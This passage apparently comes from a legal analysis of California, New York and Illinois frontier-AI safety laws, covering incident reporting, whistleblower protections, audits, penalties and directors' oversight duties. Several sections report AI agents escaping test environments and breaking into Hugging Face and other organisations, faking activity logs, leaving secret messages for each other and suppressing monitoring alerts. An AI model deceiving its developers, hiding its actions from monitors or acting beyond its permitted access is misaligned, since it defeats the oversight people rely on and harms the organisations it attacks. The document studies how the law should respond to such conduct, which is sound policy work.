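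Finally, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A coding model that hides a failed test from an engineer may be deceiving its developer, but this usually does not show a higher risk of mass casualties. The provision does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. The most likely one is the company's own earlier assessment of the model, so a company that had already rated a model as extremely dangerous could argue that a new deception did not materially increase the risk. A court should be reluctant to accept that argument, because it would leave the most dangerous models with the lightest reporting requirements.

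### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking OpenAI's test of their hacking ability and were apparently looking for the answers. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to cybersecurity tests.

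**Weights incident.** The state's best argument is that the provision covers unauthorised access by AI agents as well as human thieves, and that Hugging Face stores the weights of many models. OpenAI can reasonably respond that Hugging Face's account mentions datasets but not weights, and that nobody has reported an injury. Without an injury, the provision would not apply even if the agents did reach some weights.

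**Catastrophic harm.** The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, because they evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human directed. The reported damage is far below $1 billion, so the state would have to rely on the wider reading, under which some harm is enough if the underlying risk was catastrophic. It could cite its own lawsuit, which names power grids and hospital systems among the possible targets, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI would have the stronger argument, which is that the feared event was a disaster at a power grid and the actual event was a break-in at a company that hosts data.

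**Injurious loss of control.** According to KPBS, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI might still argue that it never lost control, since its engineers could presumably have switched off the computers running the agents, but the alleged admission would make that position awkward. California would also need to show that someone was physically harmed, for example because the breach interrupted a medical service, and no public account describes such harm.

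**Deception incident.** This category gives the state its best argument. The research nonprofit METR, one of the outside groups OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is a deceptive technique used against the developer's own staff.

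OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and that subverting the company's monitoring was at most a side effect, while the words "to subvert" suggest that it has to be the purpose. But an agent can have more than one purpose, and there is little reason to fake a log except to mislead whoever reads it. OpenAI could also argue that breaking out through a software flaw is hacking, not deception. That is true of the escape but not of the faked logs.

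The breach took place during an evaluation, so OpenAI would also rely on the exclusion. The exclusion applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour in question, a condition missing from Mission Local's description of SB 53 as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". OpenAI designed this evaluation to elicit hacking, not to see whether the agents would deceive their own developer. OpenAI's best response is that a test with reduced safeguards, in which the models were supposed to attack computers, would naturally elicit everything that goes with an attack, including covering one's tracks. The state has the stronger argument here, though a judge could see it either way.

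The condition on catastrophic risk would probably decide the argument. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get round technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). That statement would strongly support the state's case. In OpenAI's favour, the agents had a narrow goal and took little. The provision also refers to the manner in which the model deceives its developer, so OpenAI could argue that the attack as a whole may show increased risk but that the faked logs do not. The state would answer that the logs matter because they hid the attack, and that several hundred agents that can attack a company and conceal part of what they are doing are more dangerous than agents that can only attack.

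| Kind of incident | Elements probably met | Elements missing or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights incident | None | No sign of access to a frontier model's weights; no injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Evasion of control; unsupervised cyberattack | Harm far below the thresholds, unless any harm is enough |
| Injurious loss of control | Loss of control | No injury |
| Deception incident | False logs; evaluation not designed to elicit deception | Whether the aim was to subvert monitoring; whether the deception demonstrated increased catastrophic risk |

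### How California responded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the definition.

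Snow's conclusion is clearly right for three of the four kinds. On deception it came early, because he spoke more than two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the agents in late August. Cal OES may have known more than the public did, or it may have considered only whether anyone had been hurt.

Mission Local's account of the hearing mentions no report from OpenAI to Cal OES. A voluntary report could exist without the public knowing, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law. The public learned the details from OpenAI's disclosures and from investigators OpenAI let in, who agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported this one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear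 to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, even if it injured nobody. OpenAI could still have made much the same argument about risk as under SB 53, but the arguments about deception and evaluations would not have applied.

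Wiener also complains that SB 53 lacks two preventive requirements that were in SB 1047, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The Governor's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review the act requires from the Department of Technology does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and changing that definition would take a new law.

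California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could act without a reportable incident. By early September he had announced a formal investigation, and around the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

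The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on whether an incident was reportable, and reports in the Los Angeles Times, Reuters and the Associated Press do not mention a claim under SB 53. Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every proven violation. The allegations have not been tested in court. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" since the breach (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

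According to International Business Times UK, the complaint says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly reported 27. The 80 were not necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. Still, if the allegation is right, the state learned how often a leading developer lost control of its agents through an investigation, not through the reporting system it had set up the year before.

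### Other breaches in 2026

In late July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had also broken out of test environments and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Nobody reported an injury or large-scale damage, so the only reporting category that could apply is the deception incident. A model can break into somebody else's network without deceiving its developer, so if the Claude models left accurate logs throughout, their conduct was not reportable, even though three organisations had been breached. If they hid what they were doing from Anthropic, the same questions would arise as for OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that neither these breakouts nor a similar one at Meta triggered California's law.

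California's complaint also cites an incident involving Australian government websites. If an agent opened non-public files there, such as records from Medicare (Australia's public health insurance scheme), the reporting duty would not apply, because the agent would have invaded people's privacy without injuring them. Any deception that got it past the website's security would have been aimed at the Australian government, and the provision covers only deception of the developer. The location of the files would make no difference, because SB 53's list of incidents has no geographical limit.

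According to the complaint, as International Business Times UK describes it, an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. The exclusion for evaluations, one of the doubts about the Hugging Face case, seems irrelevant here because the agent was in training. But getting past a network restriction is not in itself deception, and consulting a chatbot is weak evidence of catastrophic risk.

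The strongest candidate for a deception incident may be an event behind OpenAI's October finding that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also alleges that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Suppose that an internal agent with access to other companies' networks had suppressed an alert during ordinary work to hide what it was doing. The deception would have happened outside an evaluation and been aimed at the developer's monitoring. The remaining question would be how much harm the agent could have done with that access. However, OpenAI's finding is that its agents could suppress alerts, and the provision applies only if a model actually uses deception.

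Companies can also disclose events that they are not required to report. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. Reuters also found that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

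### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe one has occurred. The different starting points can matter as much as the different lengths.

Under the reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois, a company can have good grounds to believe that something happened while still being unsure, so the clock can start in the middle of an investigation. California's SB 53 uses the word "discovering", which suggests knowledge, and a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until it has confirmed the facts. That argument is risky because California courts, when deciding how long a person has to sue, often treat a fact as discovered once the person had reason to suspect it, and a court might do the same here. But SB 53 leaves out the usual phrase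 about what someone should have discovered, which supports the company's argument.

In this example, all three laws are in force and apply to a company that uses a frontier model to run the robots in its chemistry laboratory. On Monday 1 March 2027, a robot burns a technician's arm, and staff blame a faulty switch. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, an engineer finds log entries suggesting that the model received a command to stop but carried on. She cannot yet rule out a network fault. On Monday 8 March, the company's investigation confirms that the model ignored the command.

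| Duty | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m., when the log gives reasonable grounds | Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. |
| California, 15 days, if discovery means confirmation | Monday 8 March | Tuesday 23 March |
| California, 15 days, if discovery includes strong suspicion | Tuesday 2 March | Wednesday 17 March |
| California, 24 hours, if engineers also find on Tuesday that the model still controls a robot that could kill someone | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Wednesday 3 March, 9 a.m. |

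A company in this position would do well to write one report by Friday and send it to all three states. Waiting to file in California would gain little, because the other two states would already know and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more. The report must give the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use, as it was in this example.

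California's 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police or a fire department, which may not be Cal OES. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, so it is unclear whether an urgent call to the police replaces the later report. A careful company would make the call and also file the report.

The 24-hour duty also has a gap that its purpose does not explain. Only a critical safety incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury triggers the duty, so an incident of one of the four kinds must already have occurred. If the model in the example had taken over the robots but not yet injured anyone, there would be no injurious loss of control. Unless the model had also deceived the company, there might be no incident to trigger the duty. Read literally, the law would then not require an urgent report until someone was hurt. A judge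 would probably look for a way to avoid this result, and any sensible company would call the police anyway.

Deception incidents raise another timing problem because one of their elements is a judgement about risk. A company might find false logs on 1 June and decide on 20 June that they show an increased catastrophic risk. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 June. The state would argue that a company cannot postpone its deadline by assessing the risk slowly. OpenAI knew of its agents' involvement in the Hugging Face breach by 21 July, so if the breach was reportable, the report was due by 5 August. OpenAI might say that it learned about the false logs later, but Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

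A company that does not monitor its internal agents may never discover an incident or have grounds to believe one has occurred, in which case the reporting deadlines do not help. The reporting provisions do not require such monitoring, though the company's framework may.

### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen it. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. In a LinkedIn post, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models bypassing internal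 controls.

The proposal fits the Hugging Face breach closely, perhaps too closely to cover other serious events. It would require monitoring at the stage when the breach happened, and it does not depend on injury or deception. But if a model sabotaged its own developer's research, that would not be a serious incident under this definition, because no outside organisation is involved. A model wiping a hospital's records without reading them apparently would not count either, since destroying data does not obviously compromise confidential information. The quoted text also does not mention a duty to report the monitoring results to the state. Without one, a company could detect and record a breakout without disclosing it.

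In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which works on control systems for AI, raised a different doubt. He argued that the extra staff and monitoring would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford and create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI's own account gives some support to this worry, since the company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned the Governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

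The objection depends on whom an amendment covers. If it applied only to large frontier developers, a new company would be exempt until its revenue passed the threshold. If it applied to all frontier developers, it would still reach only companies that train frontier models, few of which are small. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. A company's commercial motive for supporting a rule is a reason to read the drafting carefully, but it does not show that the rule is bad.

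The proposal came too late to have much chance in 2026. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post, and the Governor had until 30 September to sign bills, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains. In September OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, chatbots used by children, and screening against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. None concerned incident reporting. The legislature appears to have passed no version of the August proposal, which in early December was still a request from one company. Lawmakers could take it up in the session that opens on 7 December, alongside the Governor's November recommendations.

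Wiener, Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law, and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, have asked the companies to act without waiting for legislation. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they called for a jointly negotiated agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. They presented it as an addition to government action because they expected AI to advance faster than legislatures could respond.

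A much smaller change would fix most of the reporting problem. If California removed the words "causing death or bodily injury" and required a report whenever a developer lost control of a frontier model outside its own systems, a breach like the one at Hugging Face would clearly be reportable, regardless of the arguments about deception and evaluations. Developers would report more minor events, and someone would have to define "loss of control", which the act does not yet do. New York may make a similar change sooner, through its new office's power to make rules.

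## Audits, employee reports and penalties

These laws leave most judgements to the developer, which assesses its own models, decides whether a breakout is reportable and checks whether its staff follow the framework. If it gets one of these wrong, its employees are the most likely to know. From 2028, Illinois will add an outside auditor. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties, but only against the largest companies.

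### What employees can report

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code, starting at section 1107. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting, or use a contract or policy to stop them. In AGORA's copy of the act, these employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

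The ban on punishing employees who report violations is often the more useful protection in cases of misalignment, because it does not require a danger of mass casualties. For example, a safety engineer can tell the Attorney General that a manager violated the framework by keeping a misbehaving model running, without showing that the model could have hurt anyone.

SB 53's protection for employees who report danger covers more models than the rest of the law. The Labor Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, with no minimum computing power. The company must still be a frontier developer, but the protection then covers all its general-purpose models. For example, a frontier developer might train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the frontier threshold, and let it control the robots in a chemistry building.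 If the model begins to ignore stop commands, the company need not cover it in its framework or report a resulting injury to a worker to Cal OES. An employee who reasonably believes that the model could release a gas and kill more than 50 people is still protected when reporting this to the Attorney General. The wider definition should also protect someone who reports a dangerous model halfway through training, when it may not yet count as a frontier model.

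SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses an internal model to write code and notices that it has falsified a log probably has no such responsibility, although engineers like her are well placed to see misalignment in internal use. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected violation of SB 53, but protects her less if she reports a danger that breaks no law. Outside contractors may not count as employees at all.

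Protection also depends on who receives the report. The chapter protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list omits Cal OES, although Cal OES receives the companies' own incident reports. It also omits journalists, so a researcher who gives a newspaper evidence of a concealed breakout cannot rely on this chapter.

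An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this as a private right of action with fee-shifting, so a company that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees. The rules of proof also favour the employee. If a company dismisses a researcher three months after she reported a danger and blames missed deadlines, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would be difficult if four colleagues had missed the same deadlines and kept their jobs. A judge can also order temporary relief early in the case, and when deciding whether to do so must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up.

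### The quarterly report to directors

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The standard for these reports is lower, since the employee needs only a good-faith belief that a danger or violation exists. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once each quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

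If the company shares reports with its directors on 5 January and 5 April, a report an engineer makes on 10 January could take 85 days to reach them. The model it concerns might run throughout that time, because the act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require the company to suspend anything in the meantime. A more careful company would send urgent reports to its directors at once.

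The act requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" with the board, which seems to mean their substance. Telling the board only that staff made six reports and that the company closed five of them would probably not be enough. The duty covers only reports made through the anonymous process. If an engineer emails her manager instead, the act does not require the company to pass the email to the board, however serious her concern is.

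The company does not have to share that report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. This sensibly stops a chief executive from using the process to find out who has complained about him. But if the employee accuses the whole board, then on a literal reading the company would have no duty to share the report with any director, and the employee would do better to go to the Attorney General.

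California's penalty clause does not cover a failure to make the quarterly report. The clause applies to failures to send documents required by SB 53's chapter of the Business and Professions Code, but the quarterly report is required by the Labor Code. An employee could argue that the right to sue covers the reporting process as well as retaliation, but no court has decided this.

### Illinois and New York

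Illinois copies most of California's rules, including the monthly updates and the quarterly report to directors, and applies them from 1 January 2027. But the Illinois General Assembly's final text defines the relevant risks in terms of frontier models, so an employee who reports the smaller model in the chemistry building would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. That act protects any employee, not just safety staff, who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public safety to a government agency. The new law also amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting any violation of the new law.

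Illinois, unlike California, names its emergency agency as a protected recipient of employee reports. But the Illinois act expressly creates no private right of action, so an employee would normally sue under the Whistleblower Act, without California's special rules of proof.

The Illinois act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but section 30 concerns the act's relationship to other laws, and the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct the reference, but until one did, employees would have reason to worry about confidentiality.

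New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The act also does not require an anonymous channel or a report to directors, though a company covered by the California and Illinois rules will probably run one process for all its staff.

### The Illinois audit

Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first published results might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

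The Illinois act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which is section 10. That section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summary and the ban on false statements. The auditor therefore does not have to check compliance with the incident reporting rules in section 15 or the whistleblower rules in section 20. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations generally. A later section of the act gives this reading some support, because it mentions audits of incident reporting when it describes the federal rules that could replace the Illinois ones, but it does not change what the audit provision requires.

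The audit covers internal use because section 10 requires companies to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. How much the auditor can check depends on what the company commits to in its framework. If staff must suspend any internal model that disables its monitoring, the auditor should search the logs for such cases and check that staff suspended the model each time. If the company commits only to "manage" such risks, the auditor can do little more than confirm that a process exists. In a disagreement like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have to decide what the framework meant before judging whether the company had followed it.

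The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its rules. This could expose problems that a check of documents would miss, such as a head of safety who has written authority to stop an internal model but in practice needs approval from the research director whose project depends on it.

The act does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether its risks are acceptable, so a company with a weak framework could still receive a clean report. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", which certainly includes unredacted documents and probably includes logs. It is unclear whether this includes access to the model itself. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but slows technical checks.

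The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, as in ordinary financial auditing. The report must at least disclose the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from section 10.

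Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The company could easily redact a weakness in monitoring on cybersecurity grounds. Under the act, officials who ask for the report get access "with redactions", although another clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests. An attorney general who suspected something serious would probably have to seek the full text through an investigation.

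Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. This risk gives companies a reason to fix problems before an audit, but it also strengthens their incentive to promise little in their frameworks.

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a system under the state's Government Operations Agency for approving independent organisations to assess AI models. The system is voluntary, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. However, the software industry group BSA had objected that voluntary audits could become "a de facto expectation" in civil litigation.

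### Penalties

The three penalty clauses cover nearly the same failures: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Illinois also penalizes failing to have the audit done. The figures below for New York and Illinois come from the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

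| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million |
| Each later violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Companies exposed to the main penalties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

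These are maximums, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. A company can count as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is at most about 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. The share would be far smaller for the leading laboratories, so a single penalty is unlikely to change what they do. The publicity and evidence from a lawsuit may matter more.

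The total penalty depends on how courts count violations, which none of the laws explains. Suppose a framework requires staff to monitor every internal agent, and a company leaves 40 agents unmonitored for a month. A California court might treat this as one violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as 40 violations with a maximum of $40 million. Counting each day as a separate violation would be harder to justify, at least in New York and Illinois, because their legislatures set daily penalties for the disclosure statement but did not do so for violations like this one.

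Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but none of the main penalty clauses covers them. If a small laboratory loses control of a model and a technician is injured, the laboratory must tell Cal OES but faces no penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't. California may still be able to enforce the duty through its Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General sue over business practices that break other laws. SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under other laws, which supports using the two together. The laboratory could argue that the legislature deliberately spared small companies, but the legislature probably spared them only the $1 million penalty.

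A customer who lost money because a developer broke SB 53 might also be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law for an injunction or the return of that money. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty in SB 53 itself, but, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, SB 53 has no clause ruling out a private right of action. No court has decided whether such a lawsuit would work.

### Enforcement by December 2026

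By early December 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force. There was no public sign of a lawsuit or penalty under it, even over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The nearest thing to a formal inquiry was California's investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the AI industry's "compliance with California laws", which must include SB 53, but its announcement that it had subpoenaed OpenAI did not name the act. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* noted that a subpoena demands information and does not establish that a company has broken any law.

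The state has apparently had difficulty getting that information. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. SB 53 gives the office no special power to inspect a developer's records, so it has to use its general investigative powers.

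California's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, apparently without SB 53, which has practical advantages for the state. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money. The Associated Press reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. Under these claims, the state does not have to prove that OpenAI broke its framework.

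The disadvantage is that each penalty is small. Matching one maximum penalty under SB 53 would take 400 violations at $2,500 each. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 losses of control that the state alleges, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. It could be much larger if the court instead counted one for every customer whom OpenAI's safety statements had misled. The state could also try to add an SB 53 claim later, most plausibly over those statements, though OpenAI could then rely on the act's good-faith exception.

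Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. Florida is not one of the three states with frontier AI safety laws, and the request goes further than the penalty clauses in those laws allow.

California should soon have better information on how its whistleblower rules are working. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed.

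## When these duties become a matter for directors

Even if a $1 million penalty matters little to a large developer, the violation behind it may be serious for the directors. If they knew about it and did nothing, a stockholder can sue them to recover the company's losses, which might include the penalty, legal settlements and lost business.

Lawyers call this a derivative suit, because the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any money the directors pay. Someone injured by a model cannot bring one unless they also own shares. Deciding whether the company should sue is normally the board's job, so the stockholder must first show that the directors could not decide impartially, usually by alleging specific facts that make it substantially likely that the directors themselves are liable. Many cases fail at this stage. Most of the main opinions on oversight therefore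 concern whether a complaint was detailed enough, and few reach a final finding against a director.

### How the oversight duty developed

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health care company that paid doctors under consulting and research contracts. Some of those doctors sent it patients whose treatment the government paid for, and federal law forbids payments for such referrals. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this.

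In *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery had to decide whether a modest settlement was fair. A 1963 Delaware case had established that directors need not run a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect. Allen read that case narrowly. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings them timely information on legal compliance and business performance. He left the level of detail to their business judgement and accepted that no system catches everything. Caremark's directors had internal audits, staff training and advice from lawyers that the contracts were lawful. Allen thought the claims against them were extremely weak, despite the size of the loss, and approved the settlement.

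Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted and sharpened the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Two fraudsters had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at AmSouth, a bank. Its employees failed to file the suspicious transaction reports that federal law requires, the directors learned of the transactions from investigators, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Something similar might happen under SB 53 if engineers discovered a critical safety incident that the company had to report to Cal OES but stayed silent, and the directors heard of it from investigators.

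The court held that directors breach the oversight duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring the warnings, or red flags, that it produces. Either way, the stockholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, a state of mind lawyers call bad faith. A director who carelessly misreads a safety report has not acted in bad faith, even if any competent director would have understood it.

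AmSouth's directors won, even though federal regulators had concluded that the bank's compliance programme lacked adequate board oversight. The bank had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter. In the court's view, the stockholders were trying to equate a bad outcome with bad faith.

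Bad faith also affects whether a company's charter, its founding document, protects its directors. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Large companies routinely include such a clause. In Stone, the court classed a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty, even if no director gained anything from it. The clause therefore protects directors who misjudge a warning about a model, but not directors who know they must respond to it and choose not to.

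For thirteen years after Stone, the duty looked almost impossible to enforce. The Delaware Supreme Court changed this in *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. In 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread from its plants and killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving safety reports, and the warnings managers had been getting never reached the board.

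The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's dismissal of the case against Blue Bell's directors. The lower court had relied on the company's sanitation manual, its outside monitoring for contamination, and its managers' regular briefings to the board on operations. In a passage quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019), the Supreme Court reasoned that nominal compliance with federal rules did not imply that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. The opinion, available on Justia, calls it a "bottom-line requirement" that the board must try to put such a system in place.

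The requirement is modest. WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019) stresses that courts do not examine after the fact how well a board's reporting system worked, and that boards may design systems to suit their business. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) attributes the result to the case's unusual facts. But the phrase "mission critical", which the court used for subjects like food safety at an ice cream company, has since become central to the argument about which risks a board must watch.

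Boeing's directors faced similar claims after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Stockholders alleged that the board had no adequate reporting system for airplane safety and that it ignored a red flag, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021). Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at an investment bank, identifies the red flag as the first crash and adds that no board committee was responsible for safety. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Zurn let nearly all the claims against the directors go ahead. Blue Bell's board had failed to create a reporting system, and Boeing's board allegedly did the same and then also failed to respond to a widely known disaster.

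The closest precedent for a company breaking its own AI framework is the case against Clovis Oncology, which was developing a cancer drug. Federal drug rules required the company to follow the written protocol for the drug's trial. Stockholders alleged that management reported the drug's success rate in a way the protocol did not allow, and that directors saw the discrepancy and did nothing. In 2019 the Court of Chancery let the claim proceed. Similarly, under SB 53 the company writes the rules and the law requires it to follow them.

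### Business risk and positive law

Allen wanted reporting systems to cover business performance as well as legal compliance. But Delaware courts have allowed oversight claims mainly where the company broke positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations rather than voluntary standards or commercial prudence.

The Court of Chancery drew the line most clearly in Citigroup (2009). Stockholders sued the bank's directors over huge losses on securities tied to subprime mortgages, pointing to public warnings about the housing market. The court dismissed the oversight claims, reasoning that banks make money by taking risks and that punishing directors for failing to see how large a risk was would mean judging their business decisions with hindsight. The Supreme Court cited Citigroup in Marchand when discussing how much discretion directors keep.

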